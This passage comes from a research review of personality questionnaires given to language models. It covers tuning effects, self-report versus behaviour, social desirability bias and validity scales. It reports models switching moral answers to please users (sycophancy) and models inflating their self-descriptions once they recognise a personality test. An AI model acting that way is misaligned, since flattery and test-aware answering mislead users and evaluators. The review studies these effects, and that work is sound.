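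$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 z_1 + \dots + \beta_6 z_6$$

Each $z$ is one of the six scores, measured in standard deviations from its average. The regression also adjusts for model, temperature and prompt. If a score has coefficient $\beta$, raising it by one standard deviation while the other five stay the same multiplies the odds of a tuned model by $e^{\beta}$.

| Trait | Coefficient | 95% interval | Odds multiplied by |
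|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.48 | 0.74 to 2.22 | 4.4 |
| Agreeableness | 0.74 | 0.03 to 1.44 | 2.1 |
| Extraversion | −0.12 | not significant | 0.9 |
| Conscientiousness | −0.61 | not significant | 0.5 |
| Neuroticism | −1.20 | −2.00 to −0.41 | 0.3 |

Each coefficient measures how strongly a score predicts whether a model is tuned when the other scores are held constant. The paper misreads the coefficients as differences between the groups, with tuned models about 1.5 standard deviations higher in openness, half a standard deviation higher in agreeableness and one standard deviation lower in neuroticism. If openness were the only predictor and its scores followed bell curves of equal width in two groups of equal size, a coefficient of 1.48 would correspond to a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations. With six overlapping predictors, there is no simple conversion. Because conscientiousness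 has a lot in common with self-regulation, its average could have risen with tuning even though it added no significant information once the other scores were known.

The directions of the three significant changes are clear enough, although the change in agreeableness only just passes the usual significance threshold. But Han and colleagues do not compare the scores with human norms, so we can't tell whether a rise in openness brought a model closer to the human average or took it past it, as happened with GPT-4 on the BFI.

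### How far variability fell

Variability fell significantly on every scale except agreeableness, but the size of the fall is uncertain. In the introduction to their 2025 paper, Han and colleagues report a fall of 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation, but in a figure caption they report 60% to 66% across traits. The caption refers to the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that extreme values hardly affect. They don't specify a measure in the introduction, so the two sets of figures may describe different statistics. In their abstract and lay summary for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, they repeat that training makes self-reports more stable but give no percentage.

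A fall in spread would be expected if tuning mainly taught the models to answer the question. The BFI's neuroticism scale has eight items, and the average of eight random answers from 1 to 5 has a standard deviation of about 0.5. Guessing some of the time would therefore be enough to make a base model's scores vary between runs. Training could remove this variation by making the model respond to each statement, or merely by making it repeat the same number.

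### In what sense the tuned models "mirror human data"

Han and colleagues claim that tuned models resemble people in how their traits relate to one another. They predicted self-regulation from the Big Five separately for the base and tuned models, then compared the signs of the coefficients with those in studies of people.

| Trait | Relation to self-regulation in people | Base models | Tuned models |
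|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | positive | 7.62 | 12.32 |
| Openness | positive | not significant | 15.23 |
| Agreeableness | positive | 6.60 | 11.36 |
| Extraversion | mixed | not significant | 23.33 |
| Neuroticism | negative | not significant | −16.27 |

Human studies show a clear direction for the relation between self-regulation and four of the traits. The base models show a significant relation in that direction for two of these traits, and the tuned models for all four. This is a real difference between the groups, but the match is in the signs of the coefficients, not their sizes. The paper describes the self-regulation scores as standardized, but the coefficients are too large to be in standard deviations and are probably in questionnaire points. They can't be compared with human correlations. The largest coefficient is for extraversion, the trait on which human studies disagree.

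Two simpler processes could produce the same table. A base model that answers at random will show weak relations whatever its "traits" are, because random answers are unrelated to each other. In the tuned models, self-regulation rises with the four traits that sound good and falls with the one that sounds bad. The same pattern would appear if some models or prompts led to more flattering answers than others.

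### What six small pairs can show

The models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the chat assistants most people use. Size matters because Serapio-García and colleagues found that small tuned models answered much less coherently than large ones.

The number of pairs is a more basic limit. Six models with 27 runs each make 162 runs per group, but runs of the same model resemble each other and so carry less information than runs of 162 different models would. A standard formula gives the number of independent observations that $n$ runs are worth, if there are $m$ runs per model and a share $\rho$ of the variance lies between models:

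$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If we assume a moderate value of $\rho = 0.5$ for illustration, the 162 runs carry about as much information as 12 independent runs. The regression on trait scores partly accounts for this by adjusting for the model. Han and colleagues describe no such adjustment in the self-regulation regressions, so the uncertainty there could be several times larger than reported.

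If tuning had no effect on a trait and each of the six pairs moved up or down by chance, all six would move in the same direction about 3% of the time, and at least five would do so about 22% of the time. So a single pair that went the other way would leave a trait's result in doubt.

### Four behaviour tests

The second part of the study used twelve tuned models: the six small ones, Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2.5 72B, Qwen3 235B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Han and colleagues left out the base models because their self-reports were less stable. The results therefore show how well a tuned model's self-report predicts its behaviour, but not whether tuning strengthened or weakened the link.

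The tasks came from psychology experiments:

- **Card game.** The prompt states how many of 32 face-down cards win points and how many lose them, and the model names the number it will turn over. The first losing card ends the game. A higher number means more risk.
- **Implicit bias.** The model assigns one of two groups, such as Black or White, to each word in a list that includes "peace" and "violence".
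- **Calibration.** The model answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10. It then sees its answer again and gives a second rating. Half of the questions involve invented things. One score compares confidence with accuracy, and another compares the two ratings.
- **Conformity.** The model answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then sees the dilemma again with a user who prefers the opposite answer. The score is how often it switches, a habit known as sycophancy.

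These tasks yield five behaviour scores. Pairing each score with each of the six self-reported traits gives 30 possible relations, and research on people suggests a direction for 28 of them. For instance, extraverted people tend to take more risks, and agreeable people tend to go along with others more.

On average, about 24% of the relations between self-reports and behaviour were statistically significant. About 5% should be if the two were unrelated, so they were probably connected somehow, unless repeated runs inflated the count. But only 52% of the significant relations had the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance.

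The relationship between agreeableness and conformity, for example, differed between small and large models. Higher self-reported agreeableness went with less switching to the user's side among the small models (a coefficient of −10.46) and more among the large ones (6.61). Both results were significant. A high agreeableness score was therefore a warning of sycophancy only among the large models.

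Some of the largest models did better. Counting all relations, significant or not, the smaller Llama and Qwen models matched the human direction 43% to 50% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64%, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3 235B 82%, which would be 23 of 28 relations. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, and even its result is weaker evidence than the count suggests, because self-reported traits rise and fall together and the 28 relations are therefore not independent.

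The design also made a relation hard to detect. Psychologists link agreeableness to conformity by comparing agreeable people with disagreeable ones. For a single model, Han and colleagues could only test whether runs with slightly higher agreeableness scores corresponded to runs with more switching. The questionnaire and the task took place in separate conversations that shared only the system prompt and the sampling settings. The first part of the study had also found that tuned models' scores change little from run to run, which left little variation to predict switching from. The analysis would therefore find no relation in a model that was consistently agreeable and consistently sycophantic.

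### Telling a model to be agreeable

Assigning the models a personality avoids that problem because it makes the scores vary widely. Han and colleagues used prompts such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate", in three styles from earlier research, and measured self-reports and conformity. They did the same with a disciplined, goal-oriented character, using the card game instead of the conformity test.

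Another logistic regression used the results to predict whether a run had used the assigned character. The coefficient for self-reported agreeableness was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds by about 52. The coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, which multiplies the odds by 1.03 and was not statistically significant. Across the three prompt styles, the agreeableness coefficients ranged from about 3.6 to 4.4 and the sycophancy coefficients from −0.05 to 0.32. The sycophancy coefficient of 0.32 was statistically significant, but much smaller than any of the agreeableness coefficients. The disciplined character likewise raised self-reported self-regulation (coefficients of about 2.2 to 2.9) without a reliable effect on the card game.

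A high agreeableness score after such a prompt shows little more than that the model can repeat a description. The right behaviour for an agreeable character is less obvious in the conformity task, because the prompt also asks for compassion, and a compassionate person might well refuse to give up a moral judgement.

The disciplined character also lowered self-reported openness and agreeableness, although both had risen with self-regulation in the models' default answers. The relations between traits that resembled human data therefore did not hold when one of the traits changed.

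### Asking about the behaviour itself

Big Five scores predict single actions badly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. A follow-up paper, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), therefore added questions about the specific behaviour being tested. This approach comes from the theory of planned behaviour, which explains an action by a person's intentions and attitudes towards it. For the card game, for example, one item was about intending to flip cards carefully. In people, stated intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

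The researchers tested 11 models on versions of the same four tasks, giving the questions and the task either in the same conversation or in separate ones. The table shows the average correlation within a model between its answers and its behaviour. The answers are about attitudes in the calibration task and about intentions in the others.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
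| Calibration | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Conformity | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, the average correlation across the first three tasks was 0.40, which is within the human range. Under the same conditions, the Big Five's best average correlation on any of these tasks was 0.07. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task, three were significant, about as many as chance would produce, and only one had the expected sign.

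The same-conversation figures probably overstate how well the specific questions predict behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues note that models asked to evaluate a way of acting tend to adopt it. The questionnaire then changes the behaviour it is supposed to predict. This is clearest for conformity, where the correlation vanished once the questions were asked in a separate conversation. Across separate conversations, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a reliably positive relation overall between answers and behaviour. For implicit bias, the relation was stable but reversed, with stronger intentions to avoid bias accompanying more stereotyped answers.

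The follow-up also weakens the main exception from 2025. Qwen3 235B had the second-highest correlation (0.72) when the questions and task shared a conversation, but its correlation fell to −0.14 when they were in separate conversations. Its Big Five scores were almost unrelated to its behaviour even in the same conversation.

The use of human trait categories does not fully explain the gap between language models' self-reports and their behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested models with 300 new items about habits that human questionnaires don't cover, such as refusing too readily, hedging and adding unrequested detail. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. Except for verbosity, the gap remained whether the researchers measured behaviour with human ratings, with ratings by other models or without raters.

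### Why openness rose here and fell in TRAIT

The matched comparisons conflict most on openness. Tuned models scored higher on it in Han and colleagues' study, where it had the largest coefficient. On TRAIT, which scores the advice a model gives in everyday situations, tuned models scored lower on average, and openness fell in three of five model families.

The choice of models explains little of this difference. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B appear in both studies, and they had the two largest falls in openness on TRAIT. Their scores could still have gone against the overall trend in Han and colleagues' data, since the significance test pools all six pairs, but the other four pairs would have had to offset them.

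The way the BFI is scored could explain more of the results. A tendency to agree with statements that adds 0.6 points to openness adds only 0.25 each to extraversion and neuroticism, and 0.11 each to agreeableness and conscientiousness. Greater readiness to agree would therefore raise openness most, and the regression found its strongest effect on openness. It cannot be the only change, because it would also have raised neuroticism, which fell. This bias hardly affects TRAIT, which has no option to agree.

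The two tests also measure different things. Calling oneself curious and imaginative carries little risk, and it suits an assistant that developers have trained to be engaging. Advising a user to try the unfamiliar option is riskier, and a careful assistant may recommend the conventional one. Tuning could therefore raise openness in self-descriptions and lower it in advice. This fits the weak link between self-reports and behaviour, and it probably explains part of the difference between the results, but neither study tests it. Researchers could do so by giving both tests to the same six pairs.

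### Training a personality instead of prompting it

A new benchmark may counter the finding that personality in models is superficial. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used DPO to give models opposite personalities and then examined their choices. They used two categories from the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a popular personality test. "Thinking" means preferring logic and consistency, and "Feeling" means preferring personal values and consideration of others.

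The training data held 12,159 pairs of responses, each with a Thinking response and a Feeling response to the same instruction. The researchers trained two versions of each of four small Llama and Qwen models, one to prefer the Thinking responses and the other to prefer the Feeling responses. They also tried the simpler method of putting a one-sentence request for Thinking or Feeling before each task.

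The table compares the two methods on a 46-item questionnaire and two tasks. In one task, the model chooses between a slot machine with one known result and another with three. In the other, it reads a conversation about films and can accept a recommendation, reject it or ask for more information. Each figure is the Feeling result minus the Thinking result, in percentage points. A positive figure means Feeling led to more Feeling answers, more choices of the machine with three known results or more requests for information.

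| Model | Questionnaire: training | Questionnaire: prompt | Machines: training | Machines: prompt | Films: training | Films: prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 43.5 | 84.8 | 52.9 | 15.2 | 68.9 | −4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | – | 34.5 | 30.0 | 63.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 23.9 | 80.5 | 17.5 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.2 | 93.5 | 6.9 | 14.2 | 3.4 | 41.2 |

Training changed both the self-reports and the choices, while scores on three tests of general ability stayed about the same. In Llama 3.2 3B, the prompt shifted questionnaire scores about twice as far as training did but had much less effect on the two tasks. This agrees with Han and colleagues' result for assigned characters and suggests that the result may not apply to personalities instilled by training. In Qwen2.5 7B, however, the prompt had the larger effect on both tasks.

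Liu and colleagues also gave the trained models prompts for the opposite personality. They reported that the model's choices still differed from the original model's in the direction of training in 73.9% of 138 comparisons, but they counted cases with no change as successes. The published percentages suggest there were about 25 such cases. Excluding them, the share is roughly two-thirds.

The result only partly answers Han and colleagues. It shows that preference tuning can change self-reports and behaviour together when its data contrast two personalities, but not that a model's ordinary self-report predicts its behaviour. The paper also does not compare models before and after post-training, because the model it calls "Base" is the developer's unmodified Instruct model.

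Some of the changed choices may not reflect personality either. The Feeling versions tended to give non-committal answers, with more indirect replies judged "unclear" and more requests for information. In a set of lotteries, the Feeling version of Llama 3.2 3B chose the riskier option 70% of the time, compared with 54% for the original model. But it also chose option B 91% of the time, compared with 58%. Unless the riskier lottery was nearly always option B, the training had made the model favour the letter B, either as well as risk or instead of it.

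## 2024 to 2026: Socially desirable answers and other shared response habits

A model that picks option B whatever the question has a response habit, which can be mistaken for a personality trait if nobody checks. A habit of giving socially desirable answers is harder to distinguish from personality. Tuned models usually score as open, conscientious, agreeable and calm. These scores might describe how the models behave, but they also match how most people would like to be described.

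### Social desirability in people

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Edwards, who in 1953 linked how desirable people judge a trait to be with how likely they are to claim it. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025) lists drug use, sexual behaviour and earnings as topics where this bias makes survey answers inaccurate. Personality questionnaires have the same problem, because most people would rather score low on neuroticism and high on the other four traits.

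Psychologists detect the bias in two main ways. One is to include statements that are almost too good to be true, such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake", from a scale that Crowne and Marlowe published in 1960. Someone who agrees with many of these is probably exaggerating. The other way is to give the same questionnaire under different conditions, for example with and without something to gain from a good impression. If the scores change, the trait alone can't explain them.

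### One item per prompt, or twenty

In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024, later published in *PNAS Nexus*), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues used the second approach on eight tuned models. They gave each model a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for every batch so that the model could not see its earlier answers. A single item gives little sign that it belongs to a personality test, but a list of 20 makes it obvious.

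GPT-4's average scores over 30 trials changed as follows:

| Trait | 1 item per prompt | 20 items per prompt | Change in human SDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the desirable direction, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. For each of the four desirable traits, the human average given earlier, which came from other Big Five questionnaires, lies between GPT-4's two scores. So GPT-4 could look slightly less agreeable than people, about as agreeable, or much more agreeable, depending on how many items the researcher put in the prompt.

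Salecha and colleagues attribute the shift to the models inferring that they are being evaluated. When shown five random items and asked where they came from, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognized a personality survey over 90% of the time. GPT-3.5 did so 45% of the time and PaLM 2 did so 55% of the time, and both also shifted less than GPT-4 and Llama 3. When GPT-4 was told it was completing a Big Five survey, its answers to a single item shifted about as much as when it was shown five items at once.

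Some of the shift could come from GPT-4 starting to answer as a respondent at all, rather than from replacing a frank answer with a flattering one. Its single-item scores are mostly close to 3, the midpoint. A model that treats an isolated question about itself as not applicable, and so answers "neither", would score near 3 on everything. Mentioning the survey could have either effect, and the averages can't separate the two.

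### What the checks ruled out

Yes-saying is another possible explanation for the shift, so Salecha and colleagues tested it with two rewritten versions of the questionnaire, one with every item forward-keyed and one with every item reverse-keyed. GPT-4's average shift was 0.76 points on the first and 0.37 on the second. If yes-saying raises the shift in one version by as much as it lowers it in the other, the average of the two, about 0.57 points, is the part yes-saying cannot explain. Yes-saying therefore contributes to the shift but doesn't account for most of it.

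The researchers also paraphrased the items, in case the models were reciting answers they had memorized from their training data. The bias was about as large as before, so memory of the exact wording doesn't explain it, though a more general familiarity with personality tests still could. Shuffling the items and changing the temperature also made little difference.

### In what sense the bias is human-like

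The direction of the shift is human-like, since people who want to make a good impression change their answers in the same way. But the shift is larger than one would expect from people who simply notice that they are taking a personality test. Johannes Eichstaedt, one of the study's authors, told Stanford HAI, "You never see this in humans." A rise of 1.20 standard deviations would move an average person ahead of about 88% of the population.

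In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answer as 50 fictional people with known Big Five profiles. Each model answered once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. Scores moved significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. The researchers describe these shifts as comparable to those in studies of people told to fake, though the comparison is rough because the human figures come from a range of questionnaires and settings.

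A shared bias also makes a group of models less human-like. If every model gives roughly the ideal answer, the models will differ from each other less than people do, and their average answer will be more socially desirable than the human average.

Okada and colleagues reduced the effect by pairing statements that were almost equally desirable, so that neither answer was clearly more flattering. They arranged 60 statements into 30 pairs, each covering two different traits. A model might have to say whether being tidy or being kind describes it better. In this format, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The scores matched the assigned profiles somewhat less well than ordinary ratings did, though most correlations stayed above 0.50. Part of that loss may come from having 30 answers instead of 60.

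The experiment shows that models can produce a flattering profile on request and that the format can limit the flattery. It does not measure how flattering a model's default profile is, because every answer came from an assigned character.

### Whether RLHF is the cause

RLHF is a plausible cause of these response habits. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that rewarding the answers annotators prefer can lead a model to endorse an item because training rewarded agreement or a good impression, regardless of what the item is about. It adds that pretraining text can also shift scores in a consistent direction, and that changing the training objective would not remove this shift. Eichstaedt suspects both sources. He adds that nobody taught the models how to answer a personality survey during reinforcement learning, so any effect of RLHF on these answers would have to be indirect.

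The results of Salecha and colleagues contain a useful test that they do not discuss. One of their eight models was text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained without RLHF. These are the average shifts between one item per prompt and ten:

| Model | Shift in human SDs |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.18 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.36 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.37 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 |
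| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 0.98 |
| GPT-4 | 1.06 |

Text-davinci-002 shifted twice as much as Llama 2 Chat, which was trained with RLHF. A model can therefore show the bias without RLHF of its own, although text-davinci-002 may have acquired it indirectly from earlier models' outputs. Among models from the same developer, larger and newer ones shifted more. They were also better at recognizing the test, so the trend could reflect ability as much as any change in how developers used human feedback.

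Evidence from older models also points to pretraining. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, gave the BFI to models such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which were never meant to be chat assistants. All six English-language models scored fairly high on extraversion and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, a profile the researchers call balanced and well-adapted. A pleasant profile therefore evidently doesn't require training on human preferences, although the size of these scores can't be compared with those of chat models because the study turned each item into a classification task.

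### One component behind 45 questionnaires

Social desirability affects any questionnaire on which some answers look better than others, so it should produce similar differences between models even on tests that measure quite different things. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) looked for this pattern in 50 tuned models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, empathy, anxiety, religion and political attitudes. Each prompt contained one item and did not specify who was supposed to be answering.

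The researchers used principal component analysis, a method for finding out whether many measurements largely repeat each other. Picture a table with a row for each model and a column for each questionnaire. The method gives each column a weight and adds up each model's weighted scores:

$$\Pi_m = w_1 z_{m1} + w_2 z_{m2} + \dots + w_{45} z_{m45}$$

Here $z_{mq}$ is the score of model $m$ on questionnaire $q$, rescaled so that every questionnaire has the same spread. The method chooses the weights that spread the totals $\Pi_m$ as widely as possible, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. These totals are the first principal component. It would account for 100% of the variance between models if all 45 questionnaires ordered and spaced them identically, and for about 8% if the scores were random and unrelated, with only 50 models.

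The actual figure was 47.1%. The second component accounted for 12.0% and the third 6.8%. The first component was closely related to questionnaires on empathy, mindfulness and difficulty regulating emotions, with absolute correlations above 0.9. It was just as closely related to the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, a questionnaire designed to detect people who present themselves too favourably.

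The 47.1% explained by one habit refers to summary scores, not to everything the models answered. The researchers first reduced each questionnaire to a single score, using weights derived from the models' own answers instead of the official scoring key. The BFI-2, for example, measures five traits but went into the analysis as one number, so any differences between models that this number missed were lost before the analysis.

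### What the component reflects

Plisiecki and colleagues found that models with high scores on the component tended to agree with statements about inner experience, such as "When I'm upset, my emotions feel overwhelming". They call this component the Pinocchio dimension. To test this interpretation, they had three psychology students rate 300 items on six properties without seeing the models' answers. The properties included how far an item concerns someone's inner life and how favourably agreeing with it would portray a person. For 289 of the items, the researchers could compare the ratings with each item's correlation with the component.

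Items about inner life tended to rise with the component (correlation 0.23), while socially desirable items tended to fall with it (−0.39). Both relations held when the researchers considered all six properties together, and the relation with desirability was stronger. Models at the low end therefore tend to describe themselves favourably and deny having feelings, while models at the high end do more of the opposite.

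The six ratings together explained 22.1% of the variance in the items' correlations with the component. This variance is between items, not models, and most of it remains unexplained. For instance, "I consider the people I work with to be my friends" had one of the strongest positive correlations, though it is neither undesirable nor mainly about feelings.

The numbering of the answers may account for some of the unexplained part. Seven of the ten items with the strongest negative correlations come from one questionnaire, the BIS/BAS scales. One of them is "When good things happen to me, it affects me strongly". On that questionnaire, 1 usually means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If the researchers kept this numbering, a negative correlation means that agreement rises with the component, as expected for an item about feelings. Reversed items like these would make the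 ratings look less informative than they are.

Another result supports the interpretation about inner experience. When the prompt asked the models to answer as a typical human, the variance between them fell by about 61%. Many of the items where it fell most concerned mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. The models largely agree about what people experience, but differ more in whether they apply such statements to themselves without that instruction.

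Among the Big Five traits, the two tendencies would combine most clearly on neuroticism. Its items are mostly about unpleasant feelings, so a model that avoids claiming feelings or avoids looking bad would score low, even if its behaviour isn't especially calm.

The researchers suggest that post-training creates the component, because developers train models to be agreeable but not to present themselves as human. This remains a hypothesis, since all 50 models were tuned and the study compared none of them with its base version. The researchers also note that scores differ widely between models from the same developer, such as 5.52 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and −7.54 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which makes a deliberate policy less likely. The other 2026 study led by Plisiecki offers some support for the hypothesis. Its OLMo checkpoints' scores for distress and personal flaws changed mainly with instruction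 tuning, though that scale is not the same as this component.

### Current models beside 603,322 people

If most models tend to describe themselves flatteringly, that should affect the whole distribution of scores. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with 603,322 people who had taken the same 50-item Big Five test online. The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2, and each took the test five times in English and five times in Chinese.

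The models' and people's scores overlapped most on extraversion. On agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness, the models generally scored higher than people, and their scores varied less. The differences were largest for conscientiousness and emotional stability. GPT-4's extraversion score also changed the least when Salecha and colleagues added items to the prompt, and extraversion was the trait on which GPT-5 scored almost exactly at the human average in the study by Sakai and colleagues. This may be because a quiet assistant and a sociable one can both make a good impression.

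The narrow distributions need careful interpretation because the 90 sets of answers come from only nine models, which could not reproduce the human spread even if each model resembled a real person.

Unanswered items also complicate the comparison. The prompt asked the models to answer as themselves and to reply "N/A" where an item had no stable counterpart in an AI. Even after up to five attempts, 13.3% of the items across all seven questionnaires in the study had no valid answer. The rate ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. It was 27.4% for emotional stability items but below 3.4% for items about dominance or enjoying cruelty. Models thus tended to skip questions about feelings and to answer those with a clearly right answer. The researchers averaged the remaining items, so two models' emotional stability scores can be based on different questions.

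Each model still had a reproducible pattern of its own within the shared profile. A classifier trained on four of the five runs could tell which model had produced a set of answers in the fifth about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A classifier can't show whether that pattern is a personality or a more individual set of answering habits.

### Adding validity scales

Clinical psychologists deal with response habits by checking for them before they interpret anything else. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a test of personality and mental disorders with 567 true-or-false statements, has validity scales for this purpose. *Assessing the nature of large language models* lists what they detect:

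- **Variable Response Inconsistency:** contradictory answers to related statements
- **True Response Inconsistency:** answering "true" to everything
- **Infrequency:** answers that few people give
- **Lie:** denying ordinary human weaknesses
- **Defensiveness:** a subtler form of the same thing

*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) proposes screening language models in the same way and adapts the idea to their statements of confidence. Twenty models answered 524 test questions and then, for most questions, chose whether to keep or withdraw their answer and whether to bet on it. The counterpart of the Lie scale is the share of wrong answers that a model keeps. Other indices identify models that withdraw too many correct answers or make the same choice nearly every time.

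The screening flagged four models as invalid: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Qwen reasoning model and the small Gemma 1B. The correlation between keeping an answer and that answer being correct averaged 0.18 in the other 16 models and −0.20 in these four. Cacioli treats this gap as independent evidence that the screening works, but one criterion for flagging a model was that it withdrew correct answers more often than wrong ones. Three of the four met that criterion, which is equivalent to having a negative correlation.

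Cacioli also tested the indices on artificial response patterns. The indices flagged a respondent that keeps every answer and one that decides by coin toss whether to keep each answer, but not one that keeps a random 80% of its answers. Such scales are better at detecting extreme habits than moderate ones. They would also need new definitions for personality items, which have no correct answers to check confidence against.

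Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva and colleagues (2025), in *MindShift*, had already used the MMPI's validity scales on base and tuned models, with each model answering as 100 briefly described fictional characters. Scores are scaled so that 50 is the average for language models, not for people, and 10 points is one standard deviation.

| Model | Lie: base → tuned | Defensiveness: base → tuned |
|---|---|---|
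| Llama 2 7B | 54 → 67 | 51 → 64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 → 52 | 39 → 54 |
| Gemma 7B | 51 → 42 | 47 → 42 |
| Falcon 7B | 54 → 38 | 48 → 36 |

Both scores rise by a standard deviation or more after post-training in two pairs and fall in the other two, which suggests that post-training does not always teach models to present themselves favourably. The Falcon result should not count for much, because the tuned model answered "true" to 96% of the statements and the researchers excluded it from their validity analysis. However, both scores also fall for Gemma 7B.

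A high Lie score is also harder to interpret in a model than in a person. Almost everyone loses their temper sometimes, so a person who claims never to is probably exaggerating. The same claim could be accurate for a model trained to stay polite, which may never produce an angry reply. Only a comparison with the model's actual output can show whether the claim is accurate.

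## 2024 to 2026: Comparing self-reports with human ratings

If someone says on a personality questionnaire that they never lose their temper, psychologists can ask a friend, relative or coworker to fill in the same questionnaire about them, then compare the two sets of scores. People know their own thoughts but may want to look good, while observers see only part of a person's behaviour.

People's self-reports agree moderately with observers' ratings of them. *Can LLM “Self-report”?* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis in which the two correlated at 0.36 on average across the Big Five. *Beyond Self-Reports* (Huang and Hadfi, 2025) cites two more meta-analyses. One found that observers' ratings often predict grades and job performance better than self-reports do. The other found that, on average, people rate themselves nearly the same as those close to them rate them, with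 differences of at most 0.27 standard deviations on any trait.

Agreement between a model's questionnaire scores and human ratings would show that the scores carry information about how users perceive the model. A correlation tests only whether the two measures rank models similarly, such as whether the models with higher agreeableness scores are also the ones people find more agreeable. It could be high even if every model's score overstated its agreeableness by the same amount. Disagreement is harder to interpret, because the raters may have seen too little of the model or disagreed with each other.

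### 500 chatbots with assigned personalities

Zou and colleagues built 500 chatbots from GPT-4o. Each chatbot's prompt assigned it a very high or very low level of one Big Five trait, using five adjectives such as "energetic" or "unenergetic", each preceded by "extremely", and did not specify the other four traits. Each chatbot also had one of five tasks: interviewing a job candidate, helping with a crisis in public service, giving emotional support, planning a trip or teaching a difficult topic. For each combination of trait, level and task, the researchers made ten chatbots, each with a random set of adjectives.

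Every chatbot answered three Big Five questionnaires. The researchers then recruited 500 people online. Each person did the task with one chatbot, rated its personality on a 15-item version of the BFI-2, and rated the quality of the interaction.

The table gives average scores over the five tasks for chatbots with low or high levels of the trait. The last column is the correlation between self-reports and human ratings.

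| Trait | Self-report: low → high | Human rating: low → high | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.33 → 4.88 | 3.27 → 3.75 | 0.23 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.14 → 4.82 | 3.54 → 4.15 | 0.25 |
| Extraversion | 1.22 → 4.86 | 3.27 → 4.00 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 1.50 → 4.87 | 1.69 → 4.11 | 0.58 |
| Neuroticism | 1.06 → 4.87 | 1.79 → 2.76 | 0.33 |

The prompts moved the self-reports almost from one end of the scale to the other, but they moved people's ratings by less than a point on every trait except agreeableness. People still rated chatbots prompted for extremely low conscientiousness as fairly conscientious, and in the emotional support task these chatbots scored slightly higher (3.97) than those prompted for extremely high conscientiousness (3.93). Even the chatbots prompted to be extremely neurotic got neuroticism ratings below the midpoint. Perhaps GPT-4o kept doing the task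 calmly and competently whatever adjectives it had been given. Post-training could well be the reason, but the study can't show this because it used only one tuned model.

Zou and colleagues call the correlations weak and conclude that self-reports are a poor guide to how people perceive a chatbot. However, the five correlations average 0.32, which is not far below the 0.36 for people. The two figures are hard to compare. Assigning extreme personalities makes agreement easier to find, because the chatbots differ more than a random group of people would. But only one person rated each chatbot, after one short conversation, so the ratings are noisy and agreement is harder to find. The size of the gap in the table is therefore more informative than the correlations. A chatbot's self-report mostly repeated its prompt, but the prompt had a much smaller effect on how people rated the chatbot.

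Average correlations between the three questionnaires were high, at 0.85 to 0.88. A researcher who checked one questionnaire against another, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, would have found no problem.

The correlation between self-reports and human ratings also varied by task. For conscientiousness, it was 0.47 in the public service task and −0.03 in the emotional support task.

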